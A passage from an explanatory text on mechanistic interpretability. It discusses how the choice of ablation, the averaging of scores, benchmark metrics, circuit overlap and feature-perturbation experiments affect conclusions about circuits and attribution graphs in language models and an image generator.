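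Conmy and colleagues had earlier used this model to grade three search algorithms. All three searched with resample ablation or an approximation of it, but Conmy and colleagues graded them against the circuit needed under zero ablation, and none recovered it fully. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges and graded all three against the circuit needed under resample ablation. All three recovered that circuit perfectly, so the choice of reference circuit had caused at least some of the apparent errors.

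### Three circuits scored again

For the indirect-object circuit, the original test mean-ablated nodes outside the circuit, kept each head only at the token positions where the circuit uses it, and calculated averages from about seven sentences per template. Miller and colleagues changed one or more of these details at a time:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
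| Resample instead of using an average | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
| Calculate the average from more sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences with the names in the order B, A, B instead of A, B, B | Higher |
| Average the percentages of individual prompts | Substantially higher |

The result for edges is the most troubling. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, so a test that ablates edges at those positions matches their claim most closely. That test gave a median well over 100 per cent.

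The second circuit, from a four-layer model without MLPs, completes the documentation of a Python function with the name of its next argument. When edges were ablated, it scored significantly better under mean ablation than under resample ablation. The researchers who found it had specified token positions but hadn't used them in their test. Enforcing the positions changed the scores a lot, and Miller and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that the circuit performs significant computation at other positions.

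The third circuit recalls which of three sports a famous player plays, in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and mean-ablating the whole model gives roughly that accuracy. Under resample ablation, both the circuit and the fully ablated model scored 0 per cent. Scores can fall below chance in this test because the replacement activations come from a prompt about a player of a different sport, so they add evidence for a wrong answer. The original study aimed only to locate where the model recalls the fact, so the zero doesn't refute its findings.

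Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit at the level at which it is defined. This determines whether to test nodes or edges and whether to enforce token positions. For the other choices, they mostly ask researchers to state what they did and which task they expect the circuit to perform.

### Averages, and scores above 1

Suppose that a full model's effect (its score minus the score with everything ablated) is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and that a circuit recovers 3.6 and 0.75. There are two natural ways to summarize this:

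ratio of means = (3.6 + 0.75) / (4.0 + 0.5) = 4.35 / 4.5 = 0.97

mean of ratios = (3.6 / 4.0 + 0.75 / 0.5) / 2 = (0.9 + 1.5) / 2 = 1.2

Wang and colleagues used the ratio of means, which gives more weight to prompts where the model has a strong preference. The mean of ratios weights all prompts equally, and it can become useless when the model has almost no preference on one of them. If the full effect on the second prompt were 0.005 instead of 0.5, that prompt's ratio would be 150 and the mean of ratios about 75, while the ratio of means would still be only 1.09. Miller and colleagues found scores of tens of thousands of per cent on individual prompts.

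The ratio of means can hide errors on individual prompts. In the example, the circuit falls short by 0.4 on one prompt and overshoots by 0.25 on the other, and these errors partly cancel. On the real circuit, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Miller and colleagues suggest reporting the worst case as well as the average. The mean absolute error, which is 0.325 in the example, would also reveal the mismatch.

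A score can exceed 1 when parts outside the circuit work against the behaviour. If the parts inside add 5.0 to a logit difference and the parts outside subtract 1.0, the full model's logit difference is 4.0 and the circuit alone scores 5.0 / 4.0 = 1.25. A score of 1.25 is as far from the full model's behaviour as a score of 0.75. A circuit can also score exactly 1 and still be incomplete, because leaving out one part that adds 1.0 and another that subtracts 1.0 doesn't change the total.

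### Activations outside their normal range

Ablation can also harm a network for reasons unrelated to the information it removes. Suppose a head's output along some direction is always between 8 and 10, and a later neuron activates only when that value is below 3. The neuron is inactive on all normal text, but zero ablation activates it. The fall in the score could come from this unusual activity, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the head carried important information.

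Noise can cause similar damage. Averages are usually safer (here the average would be about 9), but some parts never produce their average value. Resample ablation uses only values that the part does produce, but it mixes activations from different prompts, which can create combinations that no single prompt would produce. It can also introduce evidence for a different answer, as the sports circuit showed, so no replacement value only deletes information.

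### Comparing a circuit with random ones

If a score is hard to interpret by itself, it may help to ask how likely such a score would be by chance. The statistical tests that Shi and colleagues proposed in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* include comparisons of this kind. Three of the tests are strict:

- For equivalence, the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs.
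- For independence, the performance of the network without the circuit should be unrelated to the performance of the full model.
- For minimality, removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

The tests covered two Tracr models and four circuits from trained models. One of the four, the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

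| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | unclear |

The last entry is unclear because the paper's main table lists the circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges were significantly more important than random ones.

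None of the four circuits from trained models passed the test of equivalence to its full model. The indirect-object circuit came closest, doing better than the model on 24 per cent of inputs, while the others did so on 3 to 10 per cent. The test ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that was slightly worse on every prompt would fail, while one that was far too high on half of the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no evidence against the circuit, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests miss a real difference.

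The minimality results are easier to act on. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges in the greater-than circuit and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

They also compared each circuit with 100 circuits built from random paths between input and output. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's edges. The other two were more faithful than random circuits containing 30 per cent of the edges.

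This result is weaker than it sounds, because a random circuit can fail by missing a single essential edge. If a circuit has 100 essential edges, and a random circuit includes each edge of the model with probability 0.9, the chance of including all 100 is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. This is only an illustration, since the random paths in the actual test don't include edges independently. A comparison with random circuits of equal size is even easier to pass. It is still worth making because it rules out the possibility that almost any subgraph of that size would do, but it can't show that a circuit is complete or that its parts have the roles researchers give them.

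Removing any of the four circuits did more harm than removing an equally large random circuit from the rest of the network. But when the replacement activations came from altered prompts, removing the indirect-object or greater-than circuit also did more harm than removing the entire model. This may be because the parts left running work against the correct answer, which pushes the output further from normal than replacing everything would. The effect disappeared under zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the harm from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge it by.

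### A shared benchmark

Researchers could at least make their scores comparable by using the same test. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark for this purpose. Its circuit track uses four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and four tasks: indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Each prompt has a fixed set of altered versions that supply the replacement activations. A private test set contains names and objects that don't occur in the public data.

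The benchmark scores methods for finding circuits instead of single circuits. A method must supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's edges to half of them. With f(Cₖ) as the faithfulness of a circuit containing a share k of all edges, in the formula that Marks and colleagues use, the two scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk.

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Higher is better, so methods score well by finding the parts that help the model do the task. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line at 1. Lower is better, so methods score well when their circuits behave like the full model, which means also including parts that hinder the task. Mueller and colleagues introduced both metrics because earlier work had used "faithfulness" for both goals.

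A method can look excellent on CPR and no better than random on CMD. Suppose its circuits have a faithfulness of 2 at every size up to half of the edges, and the curve then falls in a straight line to 1 for the full model. Its CPR is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, and its CMD is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Random circuits have a CMD of 0.68 to 0.75.

In November 2025, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, reported a competition on the benchmark, with eight new methods from three teams in the circuit track. These are results for the indirect-object task, for some of the new methods and some older ones:

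| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen 2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 2.30 | 1.21 |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Removal of unstable edges | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
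| Scoring of whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

EAP-IG-inputs, which uses integrated gradients with steps between the altered prompt and the original one, was the best method on average in the original benchmark. Among the new methods, averaging the scores of four existing methods gave the highest CPR, while removing edges whose effect is positive in some samples and negative in others gave the best CMD. The edge-removal method still did badly on multiple-choice questions with Llama, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. Arad and colleagues saw no clear winner, because the best method depended on the score.

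Exact patching does not score best on Qwen, where its CMD is 0.49, even though it measures the effect of every edge directly. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have run this slow method on too few examples. Exact patching also measures each edge alone, which can poorly predict what happens when many edges are missing together.

The benchmark holds the test constant but doesn't remove its influence. It scores circuits by substituting activations from altered prompts, and methods that use the same kind of ablation to search for circuits do better than those that use averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this result, which is similar to what happened with the Tracr model.

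The scores also depend little on circuits small enough for people to read. Since the integrals run over the share of edges, circuits with up to 1 per cent of the edges account for only about a hundredth of the range. A method whose circuits recovered nothing up to 5 per cent of the edges, and everything from 10 per cent on, would still have a CMD of only about 0.07. The random baseline confirms how much large circuits affect the scores. Circuits that recovered nothing until they contained more than half of the edges would score about 0.25 on CPR and 0.75 on CMD, almost exactly what random circuits get.

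The benchmark has not settled how circuit explanations should be evaluated. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues argue that the field still needs standardized evaluation, and they propose their own five-dimension framework.

### When different circuits are one mechanism

Researchers often compare circuits to learn whether a model handles two kinds of input in the same way. They may conclude that the mechanisms differ if the circuits share few edges. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested that inference in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by changing only how common the input words were.

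The model saw five words, followed by a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again, and had to copy the target as the next word. All the words in a sequence came from one of four frequency bands, or from a mixture that served as a control. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC, the edge-removal search described earlier, three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, producing 75 circuits.

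Circuits from different frequency bands had different edges, and those for rare words were systematically larger. But edges found in only one band also improved performance in the others, and the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped internal activations between bands and found them interchangeable. The circuit diagrams alone could suggest that the models copy rare and common words differently, an apparent difference they call "phantom specialization".

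Transfer could succeed even if the network had two separate mechanisms that both worked on every band and each search found one of them. The shared core makes this unlikely, because circuits for separate mechanisms would have little in common that could do the task. The swaps add evidence about the steps inside the circuit as well as its output.

Repeated searches within the same band also found different edges. When two edges can do the same job, a small difference in the data may determine which one ACDC keeps. Formal work on small networks has found many valid circuits for one behaviour. A single extracted circuit is therefore better seen as one sample from a set of workable circuits. Keeping only the edges that most runs select gives a more stable result.

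A negative finding like this is convincing only if the test could have found a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and give a memorized answer after another. In six of these models, direct ablations first confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. The same comparison then correctly found different circuits with different functions. For the copying task, the smallest accuracy difference the transfer test could reliably detect was about 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. It didn't test for specialization at particular token positions or among features within a component. A smaller study of verb agreement showed the same pattern.

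The type of ablation also mattered in these experiments. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections once the search has selected any one of them. Doing so raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. Miller and colleagues found the opposite for the indirect-object circuit, which scored higher when they tested edges. The studies used different tasks and metrics. A circuit's logit difference can exceed the full model's, so the extra connections in the indirect-object circuit may have lowered it by pushing the output away from the correct name.

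The ranking of search methods also changed. In Pythia models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC recovered 79 to 99 per cent with circuits of the same size. Bayat Makou and colleagues report one example for each of those models, in which ACDC's circuits had between 2.6 and 9.4 per cent of the edges. Performance in that size range has little effect on scores in the benchmark that EAP-IG led.

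### Overlap that comes from the extraction

High overlap can also mislead, as Sheng and Fu (2026) found in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs. Some tasks needed a single proof rule and others combined several. The rules were fixed, while names and irrelevant premises varied at random.

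One study compared a dense model with one in which 75 per cent of the weights were zero. It extracted three kinds of graph from each: a compact circuit that preserves the prediction, a wider graph that also contains the parts that carry information in and out, and a graph pruned until the loss reached a set limit. The overlap was high for the ten top-scoring attention heads but low for groups of connections, where it was sometimes close to that of a random baseline.

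The high overlap depended on how the program handled ties. Suppose 40 heads in each model have the same score and a program always takes the ten lowest-numbered heads. It will choose the same ten in both models because of the numbering alone. If it chooses ten at random in each model, the expected overlap is 2.5 of the ten heads. When Sheng and Fu randomized the choice among heads with equal scores, the overlap fell sharply.

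To interpret the percentage of overlap between circuits, researchers need at least two reference values: the overlap expected by chance and the overlap between repeated extractions from the same model. If repeated extractions share only 60 per cent of their edges, a 55 per cent overlap between circuits from two models is weak evidence of any difference. Sheng and Fu ask researchers to report which graph they extracted, how they extracted it and how they compared it with others.

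Some of their claims held up better. They trained the models further with reinforcement learning from several starting points and ranked the resulting graphs by size. The ranking stayed the same when they extracted the compact circuit again or represented attention differently in the larger graphs. They also found components that appeared in the circuits for combined rules but not in those for the corresponding single rules. Ablating these components in a sparse model reduced its accuracy on combined proofs but largely preserved its accuracy on the single rules. This is better evidence that the components help combine rules than their absence from the single-rule circuits is, because the ablation could have harmed both kinds of proof equally.

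## Perturbing single features to test a graph's predictions

Ablating a whole circuit tests whether its parts matter together, but an attribution graph also quantifies each feature's influence on every later feature. It therefore predicts how changing a single feature should affect later features and the output. Researchers can test these predictions by making the change in the underlying model.

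### From a graph to a forecast

In the constructed graph, F1 has activation 2.0. F2 has activation 1.0, the sum of 1.5 from F1 and −0.5 from the error node E2. The output is 2.0, the sum of 0.6 from F1, 1.2 from F2 and 0.2 from E3. Suppose we set F1 to zero.

The simplest forecast treats the whole graph as linear. F2 loses 1.5 and falls from 1.0 to −0.5. Each unit of F2 adds 1.2 to the output, so the forecast is

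output = 0 + 1.2 × (−0.5) + 0.2 = −0.4.

But a feature's activation cannot fall below zero, so F2 stops at 0. Only E3 then contributes to the output, which is 0.2. The local replacement model produces this value because it keeps the threshold inside each feature.

The underlying model may produce a third result. E2 is a constant in the local replacement model, but it stands for the output of real neurons, which may change when F1 is removed. If these neurons added 0.3 to F2 instead of subtracting 0.5, F2 would be 0.3 and the output would be 1.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.56. A feature that was inactive on the original prompt, and is therefore missing from the graph, could also become active and make up for some of the loss, as the backup heads do in the indirect-object circuit.

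The difference between −0.4 and 0.2 comes from reading the graph too simply. A difference between 0.2 and 0.56 would be evidence that the substitute and the network work differently.

### Changing a feature that writes to several layers

Suppressing a feature of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) by running the model and subtracting the corresponding decoder vector at each layer the feature writes to can count the feature's effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues therefore avoid this method.

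Suppose a feature writes 1.0 along some direction at layer 2 and 0.5 at layer 3, and the underlying model's layer 3 MLP writes its 0.5 only in response to what layer 2 wrote. If a researcher subtracts 1.0 at layer 2, layer 3 will automatically write 0.5 less. Subtracting another 0.5 at layer 3 makes the total reduction 2.0, although the feature contributed only 1.5. The excess can compound over many layers.

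Constrained patching solves this problem by calculating all the changes in advance:

1. Run the underlying model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, attention patterns and feature activations.
2. Choose a range of layers and a factor M by which to multiply the feature's activation. For each layer ℓ in the range, calculate a new MLP output, y(ℓ) + (M − 1) · a_s · d_s(ℓ), where y(ℓ) is the recorded output, a_s the feature's activation and d_s(ℓ) its decoder vector for that layer.
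3. Fix the MLP outputs in the range at these values, and run the rest of the model from the last layer in the range, keeping the recorded attention patterns.

Setting M to 0 ablates the feature, and setting it to −1 reverses its contribution. In the example, layer 3 now writes 0.5 less, whatever happens at layer 2, so the total reduction is 1.5.

The range has to end before the output, because if it covered every layer, all the MLP outputs would be fixed and the model could not respond. Responses inside the range are also lost. When a researcher changes a layer 1 feature with a range of layers 1 to 5, a feature at layer 3 may change as a result, but the MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5 are fixed and cannot pass that change on.

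The measured effect therefore depends on where the range ends. In the acronym graph, the "Analytics" features influence the answer mostly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" features in layer 13 and above. These features can respond if the range ends before layer 13, but a range that includes them all holds their contributions at the old values. The effect of suppressing "Analytics" should therefore shrink as the end of the range approaches the last layer.

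Ameisen and colleagues also describe iterative patching, which recalculates the features inside the range layer by layer so that one change can lead to others. This captures more of the feature's effect, but errors can cascade because the method repeatedly encodes and decodes activations with an imperfect transcoder. The wider effects also make it harder to test one particular edge. For these reasons, Ameisen and colleagues mostly use constrained patching.

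### Which predictions could fail

Perturbation experiments are almost certain to confirm some of a graph's predictions. With attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of feature A on feature B depends on A's decoder vectors, B's encoder vector and a set of fixed weights, and the graph's edge from A to B is calculated from the same numbers. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can hardly fail to confirm direct edges. They are certain to confirm the edge from A to B when the range ends at the layer where B takes its input.

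Suppose that, according to a graph, A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a token. Suppressing A will automatically lower B, so the informative result is whether C also falls and the token becomes less likely.

For the acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues reversed each supernode in turn (M = −1) and measured the total activation of the others. Suppressing the features for a word lowered the activation of the features that promote its first letter, but this result is weak evidence because the graph links them directly, which made the effect nearly guaranteed. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also lowered "say DA_", as the graph implied.

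A graph with no path between two groups of features also predicts that perturbing one group will have little effect on the other. Given "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer research model 18L answers "basketball" with 65 per cent confidence. The graph has one path from the words "plays" and "sport", which promotes sports in general, and another from the name, which promotes basketball and suppresses football. Suppressing the features at the start of either path changed the answer a lot but changed the features of the other path comparatively little. If the underlying model had linked the two paths through steps missing from the graph, suppressing one might have considerably weakened the other.

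### Adding 36 and 59

The most detailed case is an addition problem, "calc: 36+59=", in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Addition is convenient because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see which ones activate a feature.

The graph has separate paths for the last digit and the size of the answer. On the last-digit path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a lookup feature for that combination, which activates features for sums ending in 5. On the magnitude path, features for the rough size of each number lead to a feature for sums near 92. (Ameisen and colleagues further divide this path by precision.) Together, the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

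The lookup features are there because one feature cannot detect a sum in a single step. A feature's value before its threshold is the sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, so if f is that value,

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

A feature for "the sum is 5" would need to be active on both pairs on the left. At least one pair on the right would then also activate it, even though those pairs sum to 4 and 6. An intermediate step that recognizes particular combinations avoids this problem.

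Ameisen and colleagues reversed groups of features and recorded what changed:

| Features suppressed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Number ending in 6 | The last-digit path weakens, and the answer becomes 98 |
| Number ending in 9 | The last-digit path weakens, and the answer becomes 91 |
| Rough size of either number | The magnitude path weakens, while the last-digit path is unaffected |
| Lookup feature for 6 and 9 | The model spreads its answers over a range of 5 |
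| Sum ending in 95 | The model spreads its answers over a wider range |

The results support the claim that the paths are separate. Suppressing the features for either last digit left the features for sums near 92 mostly intact, and both wrong answers still began with a 9. Suppressing the features for the rough sizes affected the other path. If one mechanism had computed the whole answer, the effects would probably not have been so cleanly separated.

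Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the particular wrong digits. With the 6 suppressed, the model might add the remaining 9 to itself, and 9 + 9 = 18 would give the last digit of 98. But by the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should leave 6 + 6 = 12 and an answer of 92, and the model answered 91.

One match in two attempts is weak evidence. If each intervention had produced one of the nine wrong digits at random, at least one of the two would have fitted the rule about a fifth of the time (1 − (8/9)² = 0.21). There is also little reason to expect the model to double the other digit, because reversing the feature, unlike removing it, sends the later layers the opposite of the usual signal for a 6, which has no obvious meaning in arithmetic.

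### Correlations over many features

Case studies cover only the effects researchers chose to look at. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also ran two broader tests, each on 20 prompts, in which they ablated every feature in turn.

The first test measured how much ablating each feature changed the model's output probabilities, using the KL divergence. It compared three predictors of the size of this change: the feature's activation, its direct edge to the output, and its total influence on the output through all paths. Total influence predicted best and activation worst. The indirect paths in the graphs therefore contain information about the model that the direct edges do not.

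The second test used pairs of features. For each pair, Ameisen and colleagues compared the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph with how much ablating the earlier one changed the later one's activation, as a share of its original value. The Spearman correlation between the two measures was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the pairs rank in exactly the same order on both. In the three graphs they plotted, few pairs had a large predicted influence but no effect, or the reverse.

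This is a fairly strong relationship over a very large number of pairs, but part of it was close to guaranteed. Each ablation covered the feature's own layer and the next two, and some pairs had direct edges, for which the method nearly forces the graph and the measurement to agree. A separate correlation for pairs connected only through other features would be more informative. The test also compares only the absolute values of the graph's influence and the measured change, so a graph with every excitation and inhibition reversed could get the same score.

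### Errors that grow over layers

A graph describes the local replacement model, so another test is to perturb that model and the underlying model in the same way and compare the downstream effects. Ameisen and colleagues did this at single token positions, with attention patterns fixed in both models. They added random directions to the residual stream, added the encoder vectors of features, or changed the activation of an earlier feature. They consider the last method closest to what happens in normal use. For each later layer, they subtracted the unperturbed activations from the perturbed ones and compared the resulting changes in the two models.

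One layer after the disturbance, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 1 means the changes point in the same direction, while unrelated directions in a space this large would usually have a similarity near 0. The appendix gives a range of 60 to 80 per cent for the similarity.

The cosine similarity of 0.8 and the error of 0.4 are consistent with each other. If a predicted change has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the true change, then whatever its length, its squared error is at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 of the true change's squared length. An error of 0.4 is only slightly higher, so one layer later, the local replacement model gets the size of the change about right, and most of the error comes from its direction. At a similarity of 0.6, the error would be at least 0.64.

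As the discrepancies compound over later layers, the direction gets gradually worse and the size can become catastrophically wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalization causes the errors in size. The underlying model rescales its residual stream after a disturbance, which can dampen a large change, but the local replacement model keeps dividing by the values from before the disturbance.

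Larger CLTs did not predict the network's responses to perturbations any better. Their responses were, if anything, slightly less accurate in direction, and their errors in size were larger. Adding features had improved reconstruction and both graph scores, so a substitute can get better at reproducing the network's activations without getting better at predicting how the network responds to a change. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) were about as accurate in direction as CLTs. Their squared error was lower one layer after the perturbation, but in the largest PLTs it grew slightly faster over several layers.

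These results are compatible with the successful case studies, in which researchers suppress features on early words and correctly predict a change in the output many layers later, because the case studies are a much less strict test of the graph. Researchers usually change a whole supernode at once and check only whether other supernodes and the output go up or down. A graph could predict all of these directions correctly and still be far off on the size of each effect. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their descriptions may be accurate only at a very coarse level, and that an ideal graph would predict how changing any feature at any layer would affect any other feature.

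### How hard to push

Setting a feature to zero often isn't enough to change the model's answer. Ameisen and colleagues usually had to set features to negative multiples of their original activations. When they added a feature that was inactive on a prompt, they often made it much stronger than it normally gets. They describe the choice of strength as somewhat ad hoc.

In the acronym example, reversing "say _A" had only a minor effect on the answer, but steering it by a factor of −5 had a visible one. The researchers attribute this partly to the supernode having a single feature, whereas "say D_" has six, and partly to "say _A" acting on the output through "say DA_". They suspect that the features play the roles shown in the graph but that the interventions capture the mechanism incompletely. Some of the same information may be in error nodes or in features outside the supernode. The mechanism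 may also matter less than it appears to in the graph, and a strong intervention cannot rule that out.

Negative strengths also change what an experiment tests. In the constructed graph, setting F1 to zero already brings F2 to zero and the output to 0.2. Multiplying F1 by −2 instead makes its direct contribution to the output −1.2, which lowers the output to −1.0. This further drop comes entirely through the direct edge, which is nearly certain to be confirmed. No text could have produced a negative F1, since features are never negative in normal use.

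For each supernode, Ameisen and colleagues also chose the range of layers that most strongly suppressed the answer. When researchers can vary both the strength and the range, they have many chances to find a setting that suppresses the answer. Running the same search on randomly chosen groups of features would show how often it succeeds for groups that are unimportant according to the graph.

### A direction that works without being used

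Even a perfectly targeted change can give the right output for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this for subspace patching, a method that replaces only one direction of an activation with its value from another prompt. If **v** is a direction of length 1, and p_A and p_B are how far the activations on prompts A and B extend along it, patching from A into B gives

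act_B + (p_A − p_B) **v**.

If patching **v** makes the model treat B like A, a researcher may conclude that **v** represents the difference between the prompts. The patch works only if the value of **v** differs between the two prompts and changing it can affect the output. Makelov and colleagues point out that **v** can combine one direction whose value differs between the prompts with another that can affect the output.

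Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between the prompts, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second can change the output but is always zero on these prompts. The activations are then (1, 0) on A and (−1, 0) on B. Let **v** be the diagonal direction, (0.71, 0.71). The projections p_A and p_B are 0.71 and −0.71, so patching adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1) to B's activation:

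(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The second coordinate is now 1, a value it has on neither prompt, and this changes the output. Patching either coordinate alone would have had no effect. The patch activates a path that the model does not use on these prompts.

If an MLP has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, its second matrix must map at least three quarters of the independent directions in neuron space to zero. A search for the direction with the largest effect on the output can therefore easily combine one of these directions with a dormant one.

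Makelov and colleagues found such a case in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used gradient descent to find a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although Wang and colleagues' analysis had indicated that this layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit. The same method also found a direction for this information that the model does appear to use. Makelov and colleagues checked this second direction with further experiments on its mechanism as well as its effect on the output. They argue that patching in the residual stream is less prone to the illusion.

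Earlier researchers had found that a small change to an MLP's weights could alter a fact the model recalls, even when the model did not seem to store the fact in that MLP. Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. They show that patching a single direction is roughly equivalent to such an edit, so the edit could also work by activating a dormant pathway.

Whether this should count as an illusion is debatable. The same numbers also fit a description in which **v** and the direction perpendicular to it both carry the information, and their effects on the output normally cancel. The patch changes only one of them, so the effects no longer cancel. On this description, the layer does represent the information. Makelov and colleagues accept that such pairs are possible. But their results suggest that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components contains a direction of this kind,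 and they find it implausible that the model represents the information in all of those layers.

Transcoder features are probably less prone to this problem, because researchers don't choose them for their effect on the output. Training also does little to encourage features to write in directions along which the MLP's output never varies. But the problem can return when a feature is pushed far outside its normal range, because later neurons that are inactive on ordinary text may become active. An effect is better evidence that the model uses the mechanism if it already appears at modest perturbation strengths and reaches the output through the graph's intermediate features.

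### Predicting changes in an image generator

*DifFRACT* studies the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell] and includes a test much like the one that gave the correlation of 0.72. The generator turns noise into a picture in four steps. It processes the prompt and the image in separate streams that exchange information through attention. Each graph explains the value of only one feature at one of these steps.

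Mazur and colleagues selected the 30 most influential features in each of 86 graphs. They removed one feature at a time from the original model, at a single position, and measured the change in the other 29. The rest of the model, including its attention, ran normally. Per-layer transcoder (PLT) features write to only one layer, so the researchers didn't have to choose a range of layers to perturb or risk counting an effect twice. The average Spearman correlation between the measured changes and the graph's predictions was 0.68 for graphs of image features and 0.55 for graphs of text features, but individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90.

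Ordinary (Pearson) correlations were higher, at 0.77 and 0.74, because a few large effects dominate them, and the graphs predicted those effects well. Among pairs with smaller predicted influence, the measured effects could differ by a factor of ten or more even when the predictions were nearly equal. These graphs are therefore better at identifying the strongest influences than at ranking the rest.

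The image graphs ranked the effects of ablation more accurately than the text graphs, even though their features accounted for less of the target's value (46 per cent, compared with 84 per cent, excluding a constant). Error nodes supplied another 30 per cent in the image graphs. The 86 graphs came from the researchers' own case studies, so these averages may not hold for randomly chosen features.

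### Steering pictures

Mazur and colleagues also changed features during image generation. In ten experiments, annotators compared each resulting picture with an unmodified one without knowing what the researchers had changed. This is useful because someone who expects a cat to disappear may be too quick to conclude that it has.

Some of the predictions could easily have failed. The text stream supplied about 90 per cent of the influence in graphs of the first step but only 5 per cent in the last, so suppressing text features for "cat" should remove the cat from a picture only if done early. Suppressing them in the first two steps removed the cat from 72 per cent of pictures, while suppressing them in the last two removed it from none of 36.

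Another graph contained a feature that is active on the word "dog" and inhibits features for cats. As the graph implied, reversing this feature alone never turned a dog into a cat, because other features still represented the dog. Suppressing the dog features alone produced one cat in 36 pictures. Doing both produced a cat in 36 per cent of pictures. The perturbation strengths differed between these conditions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the inhibiting feature.

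The strengths were very large. The cat and dog experiments multiplied activations by factors between −20 and −60, and others used factors as large as −80 or +100. The usable range can be narrow. In one experiment, Mazur and colleagues amplified a feature for "right" and reversed one for "left" on prompts with a red object on the left. A strength of 3 changed almost nothing, a strength of 10 moved the red object to the right in 85 per cent of pictures, and a strength of 30 degraded 59 of 80 pictures beyond recognition.

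In another experiment, reversing the main source of a feature for reflections, at a strength of −30, removed or clearly weakened the reflection in 44 of 85 pictures. As a control, two features from the same layer that had little influence in the graph were also reversed, and all 85 pictures stayed unchanged. This makes it less likely that strongly perturbing any feature would have the same effect.

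It is also worth asking whether a simpler method would have picked equally good features. The generator tends to draw stop signs and ladybugs in red even when the prompt asks for another colour. Mazur and colleagues suppressed a feature for red together with three others, which they chose in different ways:

| How they chose the other three features | Requested colour (%) | Object destroyed (%) |
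|---|---|---|
| No intervention at all | 36.2 | 0.8 |
| None, only the feature for red | 56.2 | 0.0 |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2 | 0.4 |
| Most often active together with the feature for red | 76.7 | 21.7 |
| From the attribution graph | 82.1 | 13.8 |

Interventions on features chosen from the graph produced the right colour more often than interventions on features chosen by co-activation, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also destroyed fewer objects, but this difference shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 points and was no longer significant when a vision-language model scored the same pictures. On two other image generators, where only the vision-language model scored the pictures, the graph did considerably better on both measures. The first result is still a reason for caution, because if features chosen by correlation work nearly as well, a successful intervention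 is only weak evidence that the causal links in the graph are right.

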